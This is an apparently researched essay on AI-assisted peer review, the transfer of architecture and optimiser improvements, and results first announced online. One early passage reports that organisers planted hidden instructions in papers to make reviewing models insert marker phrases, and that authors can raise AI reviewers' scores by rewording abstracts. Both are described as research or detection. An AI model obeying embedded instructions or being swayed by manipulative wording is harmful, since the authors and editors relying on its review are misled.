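| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Scores and decisions hardly differed between the two policies. Area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy very slightly higher, but about half of that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for review length. In a second comparison, the researchers found no difference in rated quality between reviewers who had read the same papers and been randomly assigned to the two policies.

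These results show the effect of the policies more than the effect of using AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the strict policy admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into a review. This caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and the organisers rejected 497 of their submissions. Kim and colleagues excluded known offenders from the survey, and fewer than a tenth of those eligible replied, so its figures are rough.

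Despite imperfect compliance, the policies had some effect on AI use. Pangram's software classified 48% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the strict policy, compared with 35% among those assigned to the permissive one. This gap of 13 percentage points made no visible difference to scores, but it could have affected accuracy, which nobody measured.

If language models start to influence decisions, authors will have a reason to write for them. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to reword only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. For about 38% of the papers, at least one of three kinds of rewording raised the AI reviewer's rating by a statistically significant amount. Among these papers, the average gain on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash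 as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

The AI reviewers' ratings for technical soundness rose more than those for presentation, although the experiments had not changed. An AI reviewer's opinion of the evidence can therefore depend on how the abstract describes it. However, counting the best of three versions makes success by chance more likely, and both reviewers were small models. Li and colleagues also tried the strongest single method on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*. It succeeded in 20% of cases with Gemini, about as often as on the conference papers, but in only 5% with GPT, much less often than on the conference papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single rewrite by a language model raised scores without any attempt to target the reviewer. The rewrite broke no conference's rules, because authors may use AI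 to improve their prose.

The case for AI reviewers is based on the quality of their comments. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts well for detailed, constructive reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated their human review as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 evaluated both sets in a blind comparison. Former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion, contained no invented sources, and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

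This is strong evidence because the human reviews were much better than what a tired conference reviewer is likely to write. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to address the most obvious objection, that an AI judge may prefer AI prose. But they did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved the papers, and the experts' task was to help the author, not to decide whether to accept the work.

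Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In tests by CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), where scientists judged individual criticisms, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. OpenAIReview, an earlier tool by Tan, averaged 18.6 criticisms per paper with a precision of 57.6%, so more than two in five failed to meet the scientists' standard. CMU's own tool reached a precision of 95.5% but made only 4.7 criticisms per paper. These figures imply that OpenAIReview raised more valid points in total, but also many invalid ones that an author or area chair would have to recognise as wrong.

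King and Worthington's findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a model can write excellent comments and still give unreliable scores. For now, using AI to advise authors is easier to justify than using it to score papers. Losing some time to a bad suggestion is less serious than having a good paper rejected because of a bad score. In 2026, ICML offered authors feedback from a Gemini-based system before they submitted their papers, and it reports that the feedback helped some of them repair gaps in their theory or run new experiments. Neither use overcomes the main limit of conference review, because a model that reads only the manuscript has no more access to the experiments than a human reviewer does.

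### What review improves

Besides informing decisions about which papers to accept, peer review leads authors to revise their work, and some of the best evidence on revision comes from medicine. HealthDay's *Peer Review Editorial Process Yield Improvements in RCT Abstracts* describes a study that compared 496 reports of randomised trials, as first submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, with the versions finally published there or elsewhere. The abstract improved in 59% of cases, and its conclusion changed more often than any other part.

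A larger study suggests that a paper's main claim usually changes little between preprint and journal publication. *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026), by the neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and colleagues, matched preprints on bioRxiv, biology's counterpart to arXiv, with the versions that journals later published. A language model compared the abstracts in each pair. The main claim was unchanged in 39.8% of pairs, slightly different in 50.0% and substantially different in 10.2%. Claims became more cautious twice as often as they became more confident.

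The share of substantial changes ranged from 7.2% in bioinformatics to 17.5% in microbiology, according to the Chinese news report *撤稿率低一半，预印本是否更可靠？* (许, 2026). It fell from 17% for papers from 2019 to 5.7% for those from 2024. Rust suggests that authors rushed in the early years, especially during the pandemic, and that some recent preprints already include reviewers' corrections. Julian Sienkiewicz, a researcher in Warsaw who was not involved in the study, suggests that overworked reviewers may no longer read so carefully.

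If a paper's conclusion doesn't change between preprint and publication, the preprint may have been right, or the reviewers may have failed to notice that it was wrong. Journals later retracted 8.1 of every 10,000 papers that had first appeared as preprints, compared with 18.7 of every 10,000 that had not, which slightly favours the first explanation. But retractions are rare, and researchers who post preprints may differ from those who don't.

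The method may also exaggerate how stable the claims are. A journal referee who posted a critique on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, noticed that the model seemed to extract the claims from both abstracts together. It would then tend to select claims that appeared in both and miss any that the authors had dropped. Another PREreview reviewer objected to inferring that preprints in general are reliable from a sample of only those that a journal eventually published. That reviewer also pointed out that authors may make changes on their own initiative or after comments from readers, so even the 10% cannot all be due to peer review.

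The result may not hold for AI. Large AI conferences reject about three quarters of submissions, and many important preprints, such as company technical reports, are never submitted to one. A study that followed only accepted papers would miss both groups. Conferences also allow less time for revision than journals. ICML 2026 took three months from the full-paper deadline to the decision, while a journal can ask for new experiments and then review the paper again. If the conclusions of AI papers change less, a lighter review process might therefore be the reason.

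A typical AI abstract ends by claiming that the new method beats the old one by a certain margin. That claim may not change between preprint and publication, but whether it is true depends on how well the authors tuned the old method. Reviewers can seldom check this, because doing so requires training both models again.

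## Do published architecture improvements hold up when others test them?

Several research groups have retrained both the modified model and the standard one, which conference reviewers cannot do. They test whether an improvement transfers, meaning that it reappears in another codebase, at another scale or under other training settings, whereas SAI asked whether a paper's own experiments could be repeated. Anyone thinking of adopting an improvement needs to know whether it transfers.

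### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test. The Google team rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one codebase and trained nearly all of them with the same settings. Their baseline was a transformer with 223 million parameters. They compared the models on final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and on tasks such as summarising and translation.

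Of the 51 variants in the results table, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline. That count overstates the success rate, because eight of the 15 had more parameters and some were much slower. Only seven improved the loss without extra parameters or computation. Five of these added some version of a gate to the feed-forward part. The other two were RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation, and a slightly deeper and thinner model whose gain was hardly larger than the variation between repeated short runs.

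The few improvements that held up are still in use. RMSNorm and SwiGLU, the best of the gated versions, are now so common that later studies include them in the baseline. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, had the lowest loss. It had five times the baseline's parameters but needed about the same computation per token, so whether the comparison was fair depends on whether models should be matched on parameters or on computation. Mixtures of experts have since become standard in flagship models.

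Narang and colleagues considered several explanations for the many failures. To rule out mistakes in their code, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one weak variant, the Universal Transformer, to see whether tuning would help. Only two beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. They concluded that improvements often depend on implementation details, and noted in support that several of the successful modifications had been invented in the codebase they were using.

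### Nineteen newer modifications

In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with larger models and mostly newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They refer to 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on the same 23 billion tokens, using the same optimiser settings and almost exactly the same amount of computation. They did not tune any modification individually. Their main measure was average accuracy on twelve tasks, including reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge. The baseline scored 48.3%.

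Many of the modifications concern softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The $z$ column shows that change relative to the variation between baseline runs.

| Modification | What it does | Change at 1.2B | $z$ | Change at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +4.47 | +1.0 |
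| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention but after the feed-forward part | +0.7 | +3.19 | Failed to train |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the vectors that attention compares | +0.5 | +2.51 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after both parts | +0.5 | +2.45 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | Uses a simpler feed-forward function | +0.5 | +2.36 | +0.9 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some heads hide tokens from others | +0.4 | +2.15 | +1.1 |
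| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different feed-forward gate to QK-Norm | +0.3 | +1.60 | +1.7 |
| Gated + QK-Norm | Adds a gate on attention's output to QK-Norm | +0.3 | +1.23 | Not tried |
| Softmax-Cap | Clips extreme attention scores | +0.2 | +1.18 | Not tried |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.2 | +1.11 | +1.2 |
| Value-Residual | Reuses the first layer's values in later layers | +0.2 | +0.81 | Not tried |
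| GeGLU | Uses a different feed-forward gate | +0.1 | +0.20 | Not tried |
| DenseFormer | Averages the outputs of all earlier layers | −0.2 | −0.97 | Not tried |
| Diff-Attn | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.5 | −2.45 | Not tried |
| LayerScale | Starts each layer's contribution near zero | −0.9 | −4.42 | Not tried |
| Hyper-connections | Carries information between layers in parallel lanes | −2.0 | −9.79 | Failed to train |
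| Attention residuals | Lets each layer choose among earlier layers' outputs | −6.1 | −29.47 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores with the length of the text | −6.2 | −29.94 | Failed to train |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently of the others | −16.1 | −77.68 | −18.0 |

With $|z| > 2$ as the threshold, six modifications were better than the baseline, six were worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. GeGLU is in the last group, although it was one of the clear successes of 2021. It replaced a feed-forward part with no gate then, while the newer baseline already had a gated one, SwiGLU. Whether a modification helps can therefore depend on what it replaces.

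### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different scores. To measure this noise floor, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The mean $\bar{x}$ is 48.29 and the standard deviation $s$, a measure of spread, is 0.208. For a modified model that scores $x$,

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

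Softpick scored 49.22%, so its $z$ is 0.93 divided by 0.208, or about 4.47. If the researchers knew the true mean and spread, and the scores followed a bell curve, a useless modification would have about a 5% chance of getting a $z$ above 2 or below −2.

With 19 modifications, however, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the modification does nothing, and the Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. After the correction, the only improvements with p-values below the usual limit of 0.05 are Softpick's (0.00015) and HybridNorm's (0.027).

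But three runs are too few to pin down the spread. A standard calculation puts the true value anywhere between about half and six times the estimate. The baseline mean is also uncertain. A t-test allows for both problems:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{3}}} \approx \frac{z}{1.155}, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{t^2 + 2}}$$

The second formula holds for two degrees of freedom, the number that three runs provide. It gives a p-value of about 0.06 for Softpick and 0.11 for HybridNorm, before any correction for the number of tests. With this formula, a modification with no effect has about a 23% chance of a $z$ beyond 2, not 5%. If none of the 19 modifications had an effect, about four would still be expected to have a $z$ beyond 2, two of them in the favourable direction. After correction, only sigmoid attention, SSMax and attention residuals remain significant, and all three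 made the model worse.

Softmax-Cap provides a rough check on the noise. The cap almost never took effect at the text lengths in this study, so the model was practically a fourth baseline run. It scored 48.54%, slightly above the best of the three actual baseline runs.

The evidence for Softpick is better because the researchers trained it three times. Comparing those runs with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Zhao and colleagues argue that the number of modifications doesn't affect this test, but they repeated Softpick because it was the strongest modification of its type. Multiplying the p-value by 19 to allow for that choice gives about 0.10, but this probably overcorrects, because the two later runs are close to a fresh test. They scored 49.05% and 49.31%, about as high as the first. A t-test comparing only those two runs with the baseline needs no correction for the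 earlier selection and gives a p-value of about 0.017. Softpick probably improves the score in this set-up by a little under one percentage point.

The paper also describes its seeds inconsistently. According to the main text, each seed changed both the model's starting values and the order of the training data, but according to an appendix, the order was fixed. If the appendix is right, the noise floor leaves out one source of variation and is too low.

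### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

The researchers then tried 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, again without retuning. Nine finished training. Seven of those had scored above the baseline at the smaller size, and all seven did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. This is encouraging, but the seven results are not independent, because each comparison used the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven measured gains are too large.

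The order changed considerably. QK-Norm with GeGLU, which had been indistinguishable from the baseline, moved to first place, while Softpick fell to sixth. The larger models trained on only about 8 tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for the smaller ones and the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of roughly 20, so their ranking might change again with longer training.

HybridNorm broke down with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Zhao and colleagues blame a known weakness of normalising after the feed-forward part, which lets the numbers inside a model grow as layers are added. Depth alone cannot be the explanation, because Wen, Dang and colleagues trained a variant of HybridNorm with up to 512 layers, compared with 28 here, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026). Their models were very narrow, also used QK-Norm and had a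 choice of learning rates. HybridNorm failed under Tencent's recipe but might have worked under a different one.

### Why gains disappear

A new method often looks good because the method it is compared with has poor settings. The clearest measurements of this concern optimisers, the rules for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text. The usual choice is AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, took an AdamW recipe that several earlier papers had used as their baseline and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. On a model of 100 million parameters, AdamW then reached the same loss up to twice as fast. A new optimiser compared with the original recipe could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than well-tuned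 AdamW.

Tencent's baseline may have had a similar problem. It used a learning rate of 0.0003, as did every modified model. For models of 520 million parameters, Wen, Hall and colleagues generally found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008, more than ten times higher, worked best. The best rate depends on model size and batch size, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap makes it unclear how many of the 19 results would hold up against a well-tuned baseline.

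Comparisons can also favour one method by giving it more computing time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon, an optimiser first published online in 2024, with another optimiser, AdamW. Muon treats a layer's weights as a whole matrix and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. The researchers trained two small language models, of 18 and 34 million parameters, with five seeds each. When both optimisers saw the same amount of text, Muon's average loss during training was 3% to 4% lower. When both had the same amount of time, AdamW's was 3% to 7% lower, because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of its training time.

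Those timings don't apply to large models, where a good implementation can keep the overhead below 10%. But they show that an optimizer can use data more efficiently without saving time. It may not save tuning effort either. With one setting picked at random from the 23 tried, the expected result was 14% worse than the best available for Muon and 8% worse for AdamW. With ten settings to choose from, both were within 1% of their best.

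A third reason is that a model can fail at a task even when its loss is close to normal. Loss is usually a fair guide to performance, and in the 2021 study, variants with lower loss tended to do better on all three tasks the researchers checked. Sigmoid attention was an exception. Its loss was 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. The test often requires finding one particular word earlier in the text, and sigmoid attention spread its weight too widely to do that.

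The 2.4% difference in loss between sigmoid attention and the baseline is large for a language model. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the compute needed. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that a ranking by loss would have placed sigmoid attention near the baseline. Loss would have shown that there was a problem but not how severe it was, since SSMax had a higher loss than sigmoid attention, yet its accuracy fell by only 6 points.

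The paper's description of individual tasks also doesn't match its averages. The drops it lists for sigmoid attention average at most 11 points across the twelve tasks, not the 16 points it reports. The averages may still be right, but the explanation for them is incomplete.

### What a shared recipe can miss

Giving every model the same settings prevents researchers from tuning their favourite more carefully than the rest. Narang and colleagues also defend this approach by arguing that a useful improvement should not need delicate tuning, and that if settings were the only obstacle, more of the modifications would have happened to work well with the shared ones. Their argument is a good one for a small team that can train a model only once.

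Testing with a shared training recipe gives weaker evidence about whether an idea works at all, because the recipe is seldom neutral. People have usually developed it on something close to the baseline. Even similar optimisers can need very different settings. For example, the best weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at each step, was about 0.1 for the AdamW optimiser and 0.6 for Lion. Testing Lion with AdamW's value would have made it look worse than it is.

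Some of Tencent's negative results also apply only to the versions that the researchers built. Their code did not give them access to each layer's input, so they tested a reduced form of hyper-connections with two lanes and without the full method's input mixing. For LayerScale, they did not vary the starting value, which its inventors had tuned together with the other settings. Their formula for sigmoid attention divides every weight by the number of tokens, so in a text of 1,024 tokens, no token can receive more than about 0.1% of the weight, even if it is the only one that matters. The collapse on LAMBADA may come from that division and not from the general idea of replacing softmax with a sigmoid.

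Attention residuals are harder to judge. They did badly at both sizes Zhao and colleagues tested, although the team had checked its version line by line against the published description. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the Kimi Team, which invented the method, reported gains in a larger mixture-of-experts model. They also say that the favourable results for hyper-connections came from a model with 671 billion parameters. A test on models of 1.2 billion parameters without experts can neither confirm nor refute those reports, but it is good evidence that a team training a small model should not expect attention residuals to work without adjustment.

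The paper is less dependable on which production models use which parts. It states that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections and that Google's PaLM adopted ReLU². It also states that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 combine QK-Norm with GeGLU, but elsewhere it lists both among the models that use SwiGLU, a different gate.

### Do faster optimisers stay faster?

Research on optimisers offers the most thorough test of whether a gain survives careful tuning and larger scale. An optimiser is not part of a model's architecture, but papers on both make the same kind of claim and compare against the same kind of baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested AdamW and ten alternatives, many of which had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. They adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until nothing improved, and repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data. They measured speed-up as

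$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss}}{\text{tokens the new optimiser needs}}$$

In a study presented at ICLR 2026, Wen and colleagues found that no optimiser gave more than a 1.4-times speedup over AdamW. Optimisers that work on whole matrices, such as Muon, gave speedups of about 1.3 times in models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on ordinary tasks, averaging 66.98% to AdamW's 67.15%. From a trend fitted to their results, the researchers predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

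Some of the decline may come from the hyperparameter settings. The researchers extrapolated these from smaller models because tuning everything again at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken a lot of compute, and they ran a full check only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues replied that the best learning rate and weight decay change with a model's width in ways that differ between optimisers. When they scaled both according to theory, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but this advantage quickly vanished with incorrect scaling.

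Wen, Dang and colleagues again found a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters in their June 2026 follow-up. They then added Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and each update so that the learning rate directly controls how fast the weights change direction. This raised the gain to between 20% and 30%, and the gain grew with longer training. In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute Hyperball's advantage mainly to how the effective step size changes during training, rather than to better updates. If so, a better schedule might give ordinary optimisers part of the same benefit.

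Muon has since done fairly well in much larger experiments. For *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on 3 trillion tokens and 72-billion-parameter ones on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at both sizes, contrary to the earlier prediction for 7 billion parameters, although at the larger size it used batches twice as big as AdamW's. The table gives scores on several groups of tests.

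| | AdamW, 30B | Muon, 30B | AdamW, 72B | Muon, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult general questions (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon matched or beat the alternative in every comparison except mathematics at the larger size. However, the researchers set the learning rates with a rule that makes the updates equally large, rather than tuning each optimiser separately, and Qiu and colleagues consider that rule incorrect. The researchers also gave no noise floor for the scores, so a difference of half a point means little.

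*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) suggests that the benefit may also appear later in training. It compares models of 1.2 billion parameters after fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of good answers. When the models with the most pretraining data were fine-tuned with AdamW, the one pretrained with Muon scored 30.8% on school mathematics problems and the one pretrained with AdamW scored 27.8%. On short programming tasks, they scored 33.3% and 27.0%. The paper repeats only the fine-tuning, with three random seeds, so the results don't show how much the scores would change with another pretraining run.

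Muon has therefore held up better than most of its rivals, but its advantage over a well-tuned AdamW is usually closer to 10% to 40% than to the 100% claimed early on. Developers seem to find this worthwhile, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon. The guide also repeats the claim that Muon roughly doubles efficiency, nine months after the first careful comparison found a much smaller gain.

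### A base rate for new modifications

A base rate is the share of earlier claims of the same kind that turned out to be true, and it gives a reader somewhere to start before looking at the details of a new one. The two large studies of architecture provide several candidates:

| What counts as success | Modifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower loss than the baseline, 2021 | 15 of 51 | 29% |
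| Lower loss without more parameters or computation, 2021 | 7 of 51 | 14% |
| $z$ above 2 at 1.2 billion parameters, 2026 | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| The same, after correction for 19 tests | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| The same, and still better at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 5% |

A defensible estimate is that 5% to 30% of published architecture modifications give a clear gain at equal compute in someone else's code without special tuning, and about 15% is a reasonable starting point. The 30% figure includes gains that chance or a larger model could explain, while the 5% figure counts only modifications that passed several noisy tests under a training recipe that may not have suited them. Even the 14% figure is partly due to counting one good idea five times.

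The range applies best to small changes inside an ordinary transformer that have already attracted some attention. It is probably lower for an obscure preprint, because both teams chose modifications that were already prominent. Larger redesigns need to be judged separately. Zhao and colleagues excluded linear attention and state-space models, so their results are not a reason to doubt the Gated DeltaNet hybrids, which have been tested in separate comparisons at larger scale.

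A method that fails to transfer may still have worked as reported with the original code, data and settings. The base rate is the chance that another team would see a benefit, and that team should expect a smaller one than the paper reports. Several optimisers reported to halve training compute did beat AdamW in the careful comparison, but none came close to halving it.

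## Which results first announced online held up, and which did not?

Muon first appeared in a blog post, and many other AI results are now announced on X, Reddit, arXiv or a company's website. Other people use, test or criticize them long before any reviewer reads them. All nine cases here began this way. Four claims held up, four failed or proved smaller than first claimed, and the ninth case is a negative result that a company published on a blog.

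### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens used his post, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, as a headline. Alpöge had found a counterexample with the AI model Claude Fable, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a given point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible in a small region around that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere is reversible as a whole. A single map with a constant determinant that sends two different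 inputs to the same output is enough to refute this. Alpöge's map is

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Finding two such inputs takes only fractions. At $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ nearly every term vanishes and the output is $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so the three outputs are

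$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14, \qquad -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0, \qquad 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$$

The point $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ gives the same output again.

A computer algebra program works out the determinant almost instantly, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* prints a short piece of code that does so. The calculation is also manageable by hand. Call the three outputs $A$, $B$ and $C$, and wherever $x$ isn't zero, set $r = 1/x$ and $t = y + 1/x$. The first two outputs then simplify to

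$$A = t^2 + rt - Ct^3, \qquad B = 4t + 2r - 3Ct^2$$

By the chain rule, the determinant is the product of two simpler ones. The map from $(t, r, C)$ to $(A, B, C)$ has determinant $2(2t + r - 3Ct^2) - t(4 - 6Ct) = 2r$, which is $2/x$. The map from $(x, y, z)$ to $(t, r, C)$ has determinant $-x$. Their product is $-2$. Since the full determinant is a polynomial, it also equals $-2$ where $x$ is zero.

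People checked the map by computer on the day of the announcement, some using the proof checker Lean. A day later, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample in a separate proof checker, Isabelle, and extended it to every higher dimension (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). The two-dimensional case remains open.

Finding the counterexample was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that a determinant like this could have more than a thousand non-constant coefficients, all of which have to cancel. He puts the number at 1,299, but the formula in his post gives 1,329. The slip doesn't affect the result, because anyone can check the counterexample without trusting Tao, Alpöge or Fable.

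### A proof that a machine checked

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables with a required value for each, and at least one of the three must match. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, whatever shortcuts it uses.

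OpenAI posted a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean. With $m$ conditions, the running time of its algorithm is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The factor that multiplies $n$ in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so for any constant $c > 0$ the algorithm takes fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps once $n$ is large enough.

Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed rules, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the announcement claims. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did not judge the proof itself but found that the Lean theorem correctly expresses the result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational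 Complexity, that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as false, though Fortnow hadn't personally verified the proof. By then Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

OpenAI had also arranged something like peer review before publishing. 许 (2026) reported in China Science Daily (*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*) that the company asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding and verifying the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose own hypothesis was at stake. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. They planned an online review meeting before the end of the year and another in person in 2027. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build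 scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

The theorem's importance is easy to overstate. For a million variables, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ is still about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the formula gives almost no saving even if its hidden constant is ignored. Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. 许 also called the result an important step towards settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But Fortnow says the algorithm gives nothing new for well-known problems such as the travelling salesman, and falls far short of what a comparable result for all problems with easily checked solutions would require.

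### Methods that people could try for themselves

No proof can establish that a training method or a change to a model is useful, but its usefulness is easier to judge when people can try it with little effort. In June 2023 a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a way to make Meta's LLaMA models read texts of more than 8,000 tokens without further training. These models had been trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens and failed on much longer ones.

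LLaMA keeps track of word order with rotary position embeddings. The model treats each vector that attention compares as a series of pairs of numbers, and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a vector of width $D$, pair $i$ (counting from zero) turns by this angle for every token:

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/D}, \qquad b = 10{,}000$$

The first pairs turn quickly and help the model tell neighbouring words apart, while the last pairs turn slowly and mark roughly where a word is in the whole text. A text longer than any used in training produces angles that did not occur in training. Researchers at Meta and the developer kaiokendev had just proposed a remedy, position interpolation, which divides every position by the same factor $s$. A text $s$ times as long then fits within the range used in training, but the fast pairs also turn more slowly, which makes neighbouring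 words harder to tell apart.

bloc97 changed the base $b$ instead. To slow the last pair by the full factor $s$ while leaving the first one alone, the new base has to be

$$b' = b \cdot s^{D/(D-2)}$$

For LLaMA's attention head width of 128 and a text four times as long, the base used in its rotary position embeddings rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. Anyone with the model could change that number and measure the effect the same day.

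Several people tried the Reddit method. On 3 July, in *Extend context size without fine-tuning*, airaria (2023) proposed adding position interpolation to a project for Chinese versions of LLaMA. airaria then tested the Reddit method, found that it did better than position interpolation up to at least 6,000 tokens, and switched to it. The project accepted the change on 5 July. *YaRN* (2023), a paper from that September, credits bloc97 with the method and describes two later improvements, one by bloc97 and one by a developer called emozilla. By then Meta had used the method in Code Llama, and Alibaba had used one of the improved versions in Qwen 7B.

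The method had limits that the post didn't make clear. According to EleutherAI, a research group, it handled long texts better than position interpolation in models without further training, but not in models given extra training on long texts. The post's claim was about models without extra training, and it was right for those. YaRN replaced the method for many purposes within months.

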